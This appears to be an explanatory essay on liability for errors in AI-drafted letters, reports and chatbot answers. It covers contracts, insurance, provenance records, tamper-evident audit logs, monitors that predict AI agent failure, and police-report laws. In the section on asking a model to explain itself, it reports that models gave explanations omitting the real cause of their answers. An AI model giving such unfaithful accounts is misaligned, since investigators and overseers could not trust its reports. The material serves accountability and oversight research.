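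The clerk would be more to blame if the office let clerks hold back doubtful letters without penalty, if this clerk had noticed wrong deadlines all week and told nobody, or if the clerk had approved the whole batch without opening it. To judge the clerk fairly, the office could give the clerk's colleagues similar letters with planted errors and the same time limit. If most of them also miss the errors, as most doctors did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the fault lies in how the office organises the work.

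Most of the sanctioned lawyers had far more control than this clerk. They could have looked up a citation in minutes, asked for more time or refused to sign. Nobody forced them to mislead the court afterwards. The Delaware local counsel comes closer to Elish's description.

Under English law, an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee but not for an AI model, so claimants have a reason to look for a careless clerk. The employer normally pays the damages, so the clerk risks a warning or dismissal more than a large bill. An employer that defends itself by saying a person approved each letter should also have to show that the person had time to read them.

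### What supplier contracts leave with the issuer

An issuer that has paid damages to a customer may want its supplier to share the cost. English law allows it to claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a model's developer probably isn't making statements to a retailer's customers. If those customers have no claim against the developer, the retailer can't get a contribution from it and has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

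Model providers write their standard contracts to avoid this cost. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 had similar provisions:

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No warranty that the service is accurate or free of errors | The customer must decide whether output suits its purpose, and must tell users to check factual claims |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
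| Indemnity for the customer | Third-party intellectual property claims | Third-party intellectual property claims |

Both companies revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. A supplier's indemnity against copyright claims would help a company if an author sued it because the model had copied a novel, but it wouldn't help an airline whose chatbot had invented a refund rule or a publisher whose article had libelled a doctor. OpenAI's terms also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims over applications they had built on its models. A shop that built its own chatbot on one of those models might therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal costs if a customer sued them both.

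Limits on liability matter most to small institutions. Suppose a clinic pays a vendor £200 a month for a chatbot that gives false information about a treatment, and the clinic has to pay patients £60,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the clinic can recover at most £2,400, and only if it proves that the vendor broke the contract. If the vendor has a similar contract with the model's developer, little of the loss will reach the developer. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but only if the relevant legislation applies to the contract.

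Buyers of finished reports are in a somewhat better position, because they have paid for reliable content. Deloitte repaid part of its fee for the Australian welfare report. But a partial refund does not cover what the client may have lost by acting on the report.

Issuers may also try to sue outside the contract. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts claims that developers and vendors failed to disclose the risk of hallucination. Such a claim would be hard to win against a supplier that tells customers in its terms to check every factual statement. It would be stronger if the supplier's sales staff had promised that its chatbot never made things up.

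### Insurance

Insurers have started to exclude some of these losses. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted wording that excludes almost any claim arising from the use of AI from several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies. These can remove cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Two companies with the same chatbot may therefore have very different cover, so an issuer has to read its own policy.

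Individual mistakes may be easy to price if insurers know how often they happen and how often they lead to claims. If a shop's chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a year, and one in 200 leads to a £400 claim, the expected cost is £2,000. Insurers seldom know these rates. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says that "the audit trail is thin" and that the systems' behaviour is nondeterministic. A model update could also cause the same fault at thousands of insured businesses on the same day, and insurers usually rely on most policyholders not having claims at once.

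Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. A chatbot that stays at 95% still gets one answer in 20 wrong, and the policy wouldn't necessarily pay for those errors.

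### Making the deployer pay

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the company that deploys an AI system should answer for it. They compare a phone company, which isn't responsible for what callers say, with a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints. They see Google's AI Overviews as closer to the newspaper because the overviews rewrite other people's words.

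A company is liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers and bound by contracts its human agents sign. Schneier and Sanders's broader argument is that if a company could avoid these obligations by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its staff with a less reliable system. They accept that full responsibility might make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, but they see no duty to accommodate systems that people can't trust.

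This is a strong argument against letting a company disown its chatbot, even if a court prefers DeMott's view that the program is an instrument rather than an agent. It is less useful for deciding how to divide the loss afterwards. Google both builds and deploys its overviews, so the argument's main example doesn't test that problem. The accompanying estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries per second is too high, because it treats every search as producing an overview.

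Treating AI like human staff wouldn't make deployers liable for every error, because employers often aren't liable when nobody was careless. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further, proposing to hold deployers liable regardless of fault. It argues that regulation works best when it puts full responsibility on the party most able to prevent harm, because that party then invests in safety instead of in paperwork that makes it look blameless. It assumes the deployer is that party, which isn't always true.

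### The case for charging developers

An issuer can rewrite its chatbot's instructions and correct its documents, but usually can't retrain the model. If post-training rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, only the developer can change those rewards. The developer may also see the same fault in complaints from hundreds of customers, while each issuer sees one odd answer. Contracts that limit developers' liability give them less reason to fix faults whose costs fall on other people.

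A developer doesn't know an airline's refund rules and can't tell whether a hotel has uploaded last year's prices. If it had to pay for every false sentence its model wrote, it would be insuring uses it never chose, and would probably raise its prices or forbid the riskier ones. Institutions might also take less care with their own documents. It makes more sense to make developers pay for defects in the model that they knew about, or could have found with reasonable testing, and didn't fix or disclose.

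European law is moving slightly in this direction. A new EU product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not for purely financial loss. A patient injured by a defective AI system might be able to claim under the directive, but a passenger who lost a refund couldn't.

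### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law can reduce the total cost of accidents by placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For AI-drafted text, this depends on the error:

| Error | Cheapest remedy | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot quotes last year's policy from the issuer's files | Delete the old policy | Issuer |
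| The draft contradicts a figure in the notes | Compare the two | Signatory, if given enough time |
| The chatbot's search finds the rule for a different product | Correct the search software | Chatbot vendor |
| The model invents a rule when the files contain none | Train it to admit that it doesn't know | Developer |
| An update makes a tested chatbot less accurate | Test the update and warn customers | Developer or vendor |

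The cheapest remedy overall is sometimes not worthwhile for the party that pays the claims. In an invented example, 2,000 hotels rent the same chatbot, which makes up cancellation rules when a hotel's documents don't mention them. The errors cost each hotel £300 a year, or £600,000 in total. A hotel could find and block them by testing the chatbot, but testing would cost £500 a year, more than the hotel would save. The vendor could fix the fault for every hotel at a one-time cost of £100,000.

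If only the hotels are liable, the fault may persist. They could get it fixed by each paying the vendor £50 towards the repair, but they would first have to discover that it affected them all. Making the vendor pay for this kind of error would give it a reason to fix the fault without waiting for the hotels. The guest could still claim from the hotel, which could then recover the money from the vendor if it proved that the false rule came from the vendor's chatbot and not from the hotel's own documents.

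## What a record must contain to trace an error

To recover money from a supplier or prevent a repeat, an institution has to find out what caused a false statement. To do that, it needs the provenance record, which documents how the text was produced, including its inputs, model, edits and approvals.

### A letter with the wrong deadline

In this invented case, a benefits office stops a woman's payments and sends her a letter dated 2 March. Claimants used to have two months to appeal, but since January they have had only one. The letter gives the deadline as 2 May instead of 2 April. She appeals on 20 April and learns that she is too late.

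The office's staff write such letters with a drafting tool. A caseworker opened the woman's file and asked the tool for a draft. The tool searched the office's guidance for relevant passages and sent them to a language model, along with the case details and a standing instruction, which is a fixed text that tells the model how to write every decision letter. The caseworker edited the draft, a team leader approved it, and the mailing software printed and posted it. The wrong date could have entered at five points:

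| Possible cause | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The search retrieved last year's guidance | The retrieved passage and the version of the page it came from |
| The standing instruction still gave two months | The version of the instruction in use on 2 March |
| The model contradicted a correct source | The model's raw output, next to everything it received |
| The caseworker changed a correct date | The raw output, compared with the approved draft |
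| The text changed after approval | Digital fingerprints of the approved and posted texts |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. Changing a single comma produces a different string. If the approved and posted texts have the same fingerprint, nobody changed the wording in between. If the fingerprints differ, the office needs both texts to see what changed, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into the text. The office should fingerprint the wording rather than the whole file, since adding a letterhead would change the file's fingerprint.

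An investigator would start with the posted letter and work backwards to the earliest version that contains the wrong date. If the fingerprints match and the raw output already has 2 May, the mailing software and the caseworker are ruled out. The investigator then reads what the model received. If the guidance passage gives two months, the outdated page is the likely cause, and the office should remove it. If the passage and the instruction both give one month, the model probably made the error, and the office may have a complaint against its supplier.

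Each missing record leaves an investigator unable to tell some causes of an error apart. Without the model's raw output, the investigator can't tell whether the model or the caseworker made the error. Without the retrieved passage, the investigator can't tell whether the model made up a deadline or copied it from an old rule. An office that kept just the approved letter could check only whether the text changed after approval.

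The record should also show when the team leader opened and approved the letter. Unless the date changed after approval, the team leader missed the error, regardless of where it came from.

### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for describing how something such as a document or dataset was produced. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains it with the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She uses the chart's provenance record to trace it to the government dataset behind it and to Derek, who compiled the chart for Chart Generators Inc.

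PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a dataset. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a program. The deadline letter fits this scheme as follows:

| PROV type | In the history of the letter |
|---|---|
| Entities | Guidance passage, standing instruction, case details, raw draft, approved draft, posted letter |
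| Activities | Searching, drafting, editing, approving, posting |
| Agents | Caseworker, team leader, drafting tool, benefits office |

Named links connect these items. The drafting "used" the guidance passage and "generated" the raw draft, and the approved draft is a "revision" of the raw draft. The caseworker "acted on behalf of" the office. The standing instruction is a "plan", PROV's term for steps that someone intends an activity to follow. An investigator can follow the links back from the posted letter to everything that went into it.

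PROV treats each version of a web page as a separate entity, linked to the page in general. If staff have corrected the guidance page since March and the log contains only the page's address, not the version, the investigator will open the page, find the right rule and wrongly blame the model.

Version numbers can also mislead. Case (2026) points out in *Operational Identity* that a system can log every revision correctly without stating how it decides which versions count as the same document. If the office's software gives the page a new number whenever someone corrects its spelling, a search for letters based on version 7 will miss those based on version 8, even though both versions contain the same outdated rule.

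A program can be an agent in PROV, although DeMott explains that it can't be one in law. The PROV label only means that the program had a part in what happened. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the formal definition of the model, also provides that an agent that delegates work to another keeps some responsibility for the outcome. That fits the benefits office's case, but a court would decide the office's liability by legal rules, whatever its software recorded.

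PROV-DM also distinguishes using a source from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, the drafting tool may have given the model the outdated page, while the model took the two-month period from its training data. A log entry that the drafting "used" the page shows that the page could have caused the error, but doesn't prove that it did. PROV has no test for deciding when one thing derives from another, so the investigator still has to compare the texts.

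### Recording model calls and management decisions

PROV is older than today's language models and has no specific terms for prompts or model settings. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats each call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. The record includes the model's name, its provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

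The extension is a general one, and they demonstrate it with the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The printer builds a part in layers. Before each layer, a simulation scores the possible settings and an AI program chooses one. Each choice affects the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. Souza and colleagues show how to answer five questions from the record:

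1. What was the complete history of a decision, back to the first input?
2. What options did the program have at a given layer, and what reasons did it give?
3. What prompt and response led to a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later steps?
5. Where did an error begin, and how did it spread?

The fifth question would be the most useful to the benefits office. An investigator who traces the wrong date backwards may find the outdated page, and can then trace forwards from it to every other letter based on it. If there are 400, the office can write to all the claimants before more of them miss their deadlines, instead of helping only the woman who complained.

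The evaluation was preliminary. Souza and colleagues ran their queries on an imitation of the printer's process because the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. They showed that the record can answer these questions, but didn't measure how often people who use it find the right cause.

A technical history also leaves out many management decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single chronological log that includes them. Besides technical events, the log records approvals, waivers of the usual controls, and formal statements, such as one that the office has tested a system. Each of these entries names the person who made the decision and gives the reason for it, its scope and any conditions. Every entry in the log also has a time, an event type and identifiers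 for the model, dataset and installation involved.

In the deadline case, this log could show who approved the standing instruction and whether a manager had let the office skip its January review of the guidance. Ojewale and colleagues argue that such facts are usually scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails, so investigators have to rely partly on people's memories.

They published a small working program and showed that developers can add it to common AI software with few changes, but they haven't tested it in a real investigation. For each request to a model, the program stores fingerprints of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. Storing fingerprints protects privacy but wouldn't solve the deadline case. The fingerprint of a raw draft can prove that a saved copy is genuine, but if nobody saved a copy, the office can't recover the date. The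 wider design allows for fuller logs with stricter access controls, which the benefits office would need.

### Detecting changes to the log

An office that faces a complaint has a motive to tidy up its log. A hash chain makes later changes detectable by including each entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the function that computes fingerprints, record i is the log's i-th entry, and h(i−1) is the fingerprint of the entry before it. Ojewale and colleagues use the standard function SHA-256 and start the chain from a fixed word.

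Suppose entry 3 records that the caseworker changed 2 April to 2 May, and someone later rewrites it to show no change. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint, h(3). If the person also replaces h(3), h(4) is wrong because it depends on h(3). Replacing h(4) makes h(5) wrong, and so on to the end of the log. A checking program recomputes the fingerprints from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

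Someone who controls the whole log can hide a change from a simple chain by recomputing every fingerprint from that point on. They can also delete the latest entries, because the shorter chain still matches. Some evidence therefore has to be kept out of their reach, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services. If the office sends its latest fingerprint to an independent body every evening, that body can detect any later rewriting of the day's entries.

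Checking a long chain means recomputing many entries. A Merkle tree makes it much quicker to prove that one entry belongs to a large log. A program fingerprints every record, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair, repeating this until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that the woman's entry is in the log, the office gives her adviser the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. The adviser combines these with her entry and checks that the result equals the root the office lodged earlier.

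The number of fingerprints halves at each level, so a log of a million entries needs about

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

neighbouring fingerprints. The adviser doesn't need the other 999,999 entries, which contain other people's affairs.

Neither method can prove that an entry was true when someone made it. If the caseworker ticked a box marked "deadline checked" without checking, the chain preserves the false tick. The methods also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, such as a caseworker using a chatbot on a personal phone to reword the letter. Ojewale and colleagues add that a log establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. A new standing instruction on Monday and a wrong letter on Tuesday may be unrelated.

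### Rerunning the model and asking it to explain

An office that didn't keep the raw output might try to recreate it by giving the model the same task again. The supplier may have updated the model since March, though, and the office may have changed its guidance. Even with everything the same, the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose it gets the deadline wrong once in 200 letters, and the investigator reruns the task 50 times. The chance of seeing no error at all is

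0.995^50 ≈ 0.78

or 78%. Fifty correct letters would therefore do little to clear the model.

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) repeated one experiment because its two halves had run two days apart and the supplier could have altered the model in between. The results barely changed. But a complaint about a letter may arrive months after the letter was sent, and by then the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

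Rerunning a model on saved inputs is useful mainly for testing a suspected cause of an error. The investigator could run the task 100 times with the old guidance passage and 100 times with the current one. If the wrong deadline appears 95 times with the old passage and twice with the current one, the old passage is very probably the cause. But the reruns can't recover the draft that the caseworker saw, so they can't rule out that the caseworker also typed the wrong date.

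The investigator could also ask the model why it wrote 2 May. In a new conversation the model has no memory of the letter, so it can only generate a plausible explanation from what the investigator shows it. An explanation given at the time isn't reliable either. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

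Arslan encountered a related problem when a model had to find a fault and also rate the evidence it had received. A model that fails to find the fault may rate the evidence as missing because it failed, so Arslan left the ratings out. The model's explanation can suggest what to check, such as a particular page of guidance, but the office shouldn't treat it as a finding.

### Auditors that repeat other people's conclusions

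An investigator often reads reports by the people or programs involved instead of the original documents. Arslan's study tested how well this works when language models are both the participants and the auditor. Six AI programs handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, from certifying materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan planted a fault, such as a missing record or an inconsistent quantity, at one of the first five steps. Each program filed a report and could name the step it suspected. Another model, acting as auditor, tried to identify where the fault began.

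The auditor mostly repeated what the programs had flagged. In 59.5% of cases in one set of runs, no program named the right step. The auditor found the right step in only 4.1% of those cases, although random guessing would have found it in 20%. When the auditor read the original documents instead, it found the right step in 60.3%.

Arslan then deleted one line from the reports, the one naming the suspected step, and left everything else unchanged. The effect depended on whether the programs had been right:

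| The programs' suspicions | Auditor's accuracy with the line | Without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Correct | 70.5% | 55.7% |

Removing the line raises accuracy by about 41 points when the suspicions are wrong and lowers it by about 15 when they are right. On these figures, removing it improves overall accuracy if the suspicions are wrong more than about 26% of the time. Stronger auditing models also did 8.5 to 39 points better without a wrong suspicion. In a second simulation, about software development, removing wrong suspicions helped even more, and removing correct ones did no clear harm.

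False alarms also misled the auditor. In runs with no fault, it never accused anyone when all six programs reported nothing wrong, but when one raised a false alarm, it blamed an innocent party in 34% or 63% of cases, depending on which model ran the supply chain.

The study has some weaknesses. Arslan originally wanted to test whether shared responsibility makes programs report fewer problems as more companies join the chain, and found no support for that idea. The test that deleted one line was exploratory and added later, though the main result held up when Arslan repeated it with other auditors. The supply chains were artificial, and the study didn't test people.

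People sometimes pass on conclusions in the same way, as the chief constable of West Midlands Police did with his colleagues' account of a Google search. The benefits office could reduce this risk by giving its investigator the retrieved passage and the drafts before the caseworker's theory. Arslan similarly suggests storing observations and conclusions in separate fields, so an auditor can examine the evidence without seeing what others concluded.

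### Measuring each party's share

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for records. They must let people calculate how much each party contributed to a harm, tie that contribution to verified records of what happened, and be available early enough for someone to stop the system before it does harm.

They define a party's contribution as the difference between two probabilities:

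contribution = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without that party's relevant decisions)

Suppose the benefits office had a 90% chance of sending a wrong deadline, given the outdated page and the team leader's hurried approval. With a current page the chance would have been 5%, and with a careful approval 30%. The employee who maintains the page then contributed 85 percentage points, and the team leader contributed 60. These add up to more than 90 because either person alone could have prevented most of the risk.

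Hu and colleagues assign each party responsibility in proportion to its contribution, but only if that party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap and didn't. If the page's maintainer and the team leader could both have foreseen the error and no responsibility remains, the maintainer bears 59% and the team leader 41%.

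Nobody can observe the second probability, because it concerns events that didn't happen. Hu and colleagues accept this and suggest estimating it with reruns and controlled changes. The office could, for example, compare results from the old and new passages. Estimating what a more careful team leader would have noticed is harder, and a small change to that estimate would alter both shares.

Their experiments tested the narrower question of whether trained monitoring programs could predict, from the first part of an AI agent's work, that the agent was about to fail. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as browsing websites or sending emails. The monitors did better than chance on four sets of test tasks, and better than a language model that judged the same work without special training.

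One kind of monitor sorted the agents' behaviour into human-readable categories. In the web-browsing tasks, a search that didn't fit the task had a risk score of 0.51, compared with 0.04 for a well-targeted search. The ill-fitting searches appeared, on average, a quarter of the way through. In customer-service tasks, refusing or handing over a request that fell outside company policy scored 0.34, based on only 31 examples.

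These results support early warnings much better than they support assigning shares of responsibility. A badly chosen search may predict failure because it causes the failure, or because difficult tasks lead to both bad searches and failure. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor search to the developer of one of the agent's tools, but this is their interpretation, not an experimental result. An early warning could still help the benefits office if its software held back any letter whose deadline didn't match the current rule, which wouldn't require anyone to calculate shares of blame.

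### Tracing an unknown agent to its owner

The woman knows who sent her letter because the office's name is at the top, but someone who receives messages from an AI agent may have no idea who runs it. Suppose a badly configured agent sends the benefits office thousands of pointless enquiries. The office can see the messages but can't tell who is responsible for them. The vendor that hosts the agent's model knows which customer account is using it, but doesn't know that this customer's agent is causing trouble.

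Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to link an agent to the customer account it runs under. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a marker in something the agent will read, such as a made-up reference number in a reply to one of the agent's enquiries. The agent sends the reply to its model, so the number is recorded in the model vendor's logs next to the customer's account. The authorised body then gives the vendor the number and a short period of logs to search.

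In tests where the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide, a simple text search found every reference code researchers had put into conversations. Markers on web pages don't always reach the model, because an agent's software may discard parts of a page first. Visible markers still reached the model more than 60% of the time when another language model extracted the page's content first.

Exact codes fail when software changes the wording, as when it transcribes a phone call. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues combine broader features, such as the caller's mood and way of speaking. They put five features into each test conversation and counted a match if the vendor's software detected at least three. This found 96.4% of the marked conversations but also matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. With 10,000 other conversations in the time window, about 150 would match by mistake, so the vendor would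 need a stricter threshold or further evidence before acting against anyone.

The method only works if a vendor hosts the model and keeps logs, so it can't trace an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers. It identifies an account rather than the person who made the decisions. That is still more specific than a watermark, a hidden pattern in generated text that at best identifies the model, which many customers share.

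Such searches could expose innocent customers. Chocron and colleagues would therefore accept requests only from authorised bodies, record each request and have the vendor run the search internally, so that the requester doesn't see unrelated conversations.

### Privacy, cost and staff surveillance

The record needed to trace the error in the deadline case contains the woman's income, perhaps details of her health, and every draft about her. A leak of a more complete record could do more harm. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal text as possible in the log and storing fuller records separately, where fewer people can open them. This also lets the office erase the stored text when it has to delete personal data, while leaving the fingerprint in the chain, where it still matches the entries around it. Statute determines how long the office must or may keep the text.

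A fingerprint alone doesn't always protect privacy. Someone who has the fingerprint of a date of birth can compute the fingerprints of all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and see which one matches. The office can prevent this by adding a long random string to the date before fingerprinting it and keeping that string secret.

Records of letters are cheap to store. If the prompt, passages and drafts for each letter take up 100 kilobytes, 20,000 letters a year need 2 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Most of the cost comes from connecting the drafting tool, the guidance system and the mailing software so that they all record the same letter under the same number, and from paying people to examine the results. A busy chatbot can produce millions of entries, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that nobody can use such a log without software to search and summarise it.

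Hu and colleagues consider the objection that detailed records favour rich organisations and delay useful systems. They reply that lack of trust holds back AI agents more than cost does, citing research on public trust in self-driving cars. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a small charity that can't afford record-keeping software. The charity could still save the prompt, the raw draft and the final letter in a dated folder. That would often be enough to tell a model's error from an employee's, though it wouldn't prove that nobody had altered the files.

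Records of edits and approvals also show how fast each employee works. Managers could use them to rank staff or discipline the slowest, and employees who expect this may leave letters open on the screen to look thorough. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for monitoring workers, and recommend recording who views the logs. The office could go further and check individual approval times only when it investigates an error.

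The information the log includes about managers matters as much as who can read the log. An approval after 80 seconds looks careless unless the log also records the daily quota the team leader had to meet.

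## Laws on keeping drafts and disclosing AI use

Most institutions can decide which records of AI drafting to keep, but some laws now set a minimum. These laws can require an institution to tell readers that AI helped write a text, to keep the drafts and logs, or to let outsiders see them.

Each duty achieves less without the others. A label on the letter with the wrong appeal deadline would have warned the claimant that a model helped write it, but wouldn't have shown where the date came from. An office that keeps every draft and shows them to nobody can trace its own errors, while the claimant has to take its word for the result. A right to see the drafts is worthless if the office has deleted them. Even so, legislators have usually imposed these duties separately:

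| Rule | Tell readers | Keep records | Let outsiders see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's police-report law | Yes | No | No |
| California's police-report law, SB 524 | Yes | First draft and audit trail | No new right |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), on published text | Yes, unless a person reviewed it and someone is responsible for it | No | No |
| California's AB 3030, on patient messages | Yes, unless a licensed professional reviewed it | No | No |
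| US broker rules | No general duty to mention AI | Yes, usually for three years | Regulators |
| Freedom-of-information laws | No | Only under separate laws | Anyone, with exceptions |

### From body camera to police report

Prosecutors rely on police reports when deciding whether to charge someone, and defence lawyers use them to question officers in court. In 2024, Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, launched Draft One to write first drafts of these reports from the cameras' audio.

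Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer drafts a report with the software. When the officer stops recording, the software uploads and transcribes the audio. About five minutes later, the officer can select the recording, enter the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and choose a length of up to about 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate notes. A language model then turns the transcript and notes into a narrative, written by default as if the officer were speaking. It leaves placeholders where the audio didn't supply a fact, which the officer must fill in or delete.

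The microphone also picks up irrelevant sounds. In Heber City, Utah, a Disney film was playing in the background of a police call, and the draft reported that the officer had turned into a frog, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). It would be much harder to catch a draft that said a suspect reached "into" his waistband instead of "toward" it, and that error could help justify a search or a shooting.

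Departments can switch on several checks in Draft One. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim about an international spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another makes the officer change between 10% and 40% of the words, though reordering words counts as a change. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and arrests, but departments can lift both restrictions. Before using the text, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it and believe it matches their memory.

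These checks show that someone has handled the text, but an officer could pass all of them without comparing the draft with the recording. When a department creates a new user role, people in that role can by default generate drafts from transcripts even without permission to watch the video.

### Why the drafts disappeared

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One didn't save the text it generated. Officers edited the draft in a browser window and pasted it into the department's records system, and the original was lost when they closed the window. After that, the only way to tell the model's sentences from the officer's was to rely on the officer's memory.

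The software kept a log, but it recorded little more than when an officer requested a draft and signed the statement. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it put a disclosure line in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". A label for readers can therefore also help an institution find its own AI-assisted texts. Axon had been tracking which reports used Draft One all along, and it exported a list for the police in Frederick, Colorado, when a journalist asked for those reports.

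An Axon product manager said at a roundtable that the company didn't store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon also told Ars Technica, for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that the product follows the ordinary police practice of saving only the final report. Another Axon employee said that officers who use a word processor don't have to keep every draft. According to the user guide, the design also prevents copies of reports from building up outside the department's own records system.

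The comparison with a word processor is weak because a false sentence in a Draft One report may come from the transcript or the model, whereas every false sentence in a report an officer types alone is the officer's. The recording survives, so a court can still check what people said. But if the report states that the suspect made a threatening gesture, the audio can't show whether the officer saw the gesture or the model guessed at it from the conversation. EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI, and that this would be hard to disprove.

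### What Utah and California now require

Utah passed the first of the two state laws, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025. It requires a disclaimer on any police report that generative AI helped to write, and the report's author must certify that they have read the report and checked its accuracy. The law doesn't require anyone to keep the draft, so an officer can comply without keeping a record of what the model wrote.

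California's SB 524, signed on 10 October 2025, goes further. AGORA's *California SB 524*, an unofficial copy of the enacted text, shows that each police agency must have a policy with these requirements:

1. The report names every AI program used and states, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
2. The officer signs to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

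The law also makes the agency keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

Nothing in SB 524 gives judges, defence lawyers or auditors access to the first draft, though EFF describes it as something they could readily consult, and that may have been the purpose. Journalists will often fail to get these drafts, because California's public-records law lets police withhold investigation files. Defendants have a better chance, since prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence. California's rules on criminal evidence also require prosecutors to hand over relevant statements by their witnesses, but SB 524 may close this route because it provides that a draft isn't the officer's statement.

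The definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers systems that write a narrative from camera footage or an officer's dictated report, but arguably not an ordinary chatbot that turns an officer's typed notes into text the officer pastes into a report, although the risk of fabrication is the same.

In a 2026 study described by SmarterArticles, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues gave 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 experienced supervisors. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, but did no better than chance at identifying them. Without a label disclosing AI use, a sergeant can't tell which reports to compare with the recording.

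Other states have left the matter to police and prosecutors. Wyoming had no law requiring disclosure or the keeping of drafts when three of its police departments tested report-writing tools in 2026. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse narratives written with AI's help. In November 2026, the prosecutors' office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). Prosecutors can impose such rules quickly because police need them to use their reports.

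### Evidence on compliance

When California's governor signed SB 524, which requires departments to keep drafts, Axon's Draft One couldn't meet that requirement. Axon responded by announcing a feature for December 2025 that saves the original draft. The feature is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies. A California department that uses Draft One and never turns the feature on would break the law unless it saved the drafts some other way.

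One Axon option deletes a draft when the department deletes the recording it is based on. A department that keeps its reports longer than its recordings would lose the draft too early, and Axon's guide warns against using the option in that case.

The saved draft also won't settle every dispute. The software doesn't store the notes an officer types or dictates before the model writes. If the draft includes a statement that the suspect smelled of alcohol, an investigator can't tell whether the officer supplied that detail. The law requires the first narrative that the AI produced, but according to the guide, the saved copy is the version the officer saw before inserting it into the report. These may differ, because the officer can ask for a shorter or longer version, or add details, before inserting the text.

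Little is known about what officers do in practice. The San Diego Police Department (2025) issued an order to comply with SB 524, noting that it needed a policy whether or not it used AI. The order's summary of the law follows the bill as introduced rather than the final text, which allows the disclosure to go in the body of the report instead of on each page. In July 2026 the department asked companies for information about report-writing tools (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The order is evidence of compliance on paper, but to test compliance in practice, an auditor would have to compare a list of everyone who used the software with the reports they filed, looking for missing labels and drafts. SB 524 doesn't require such audits and sets no penalty for violations.

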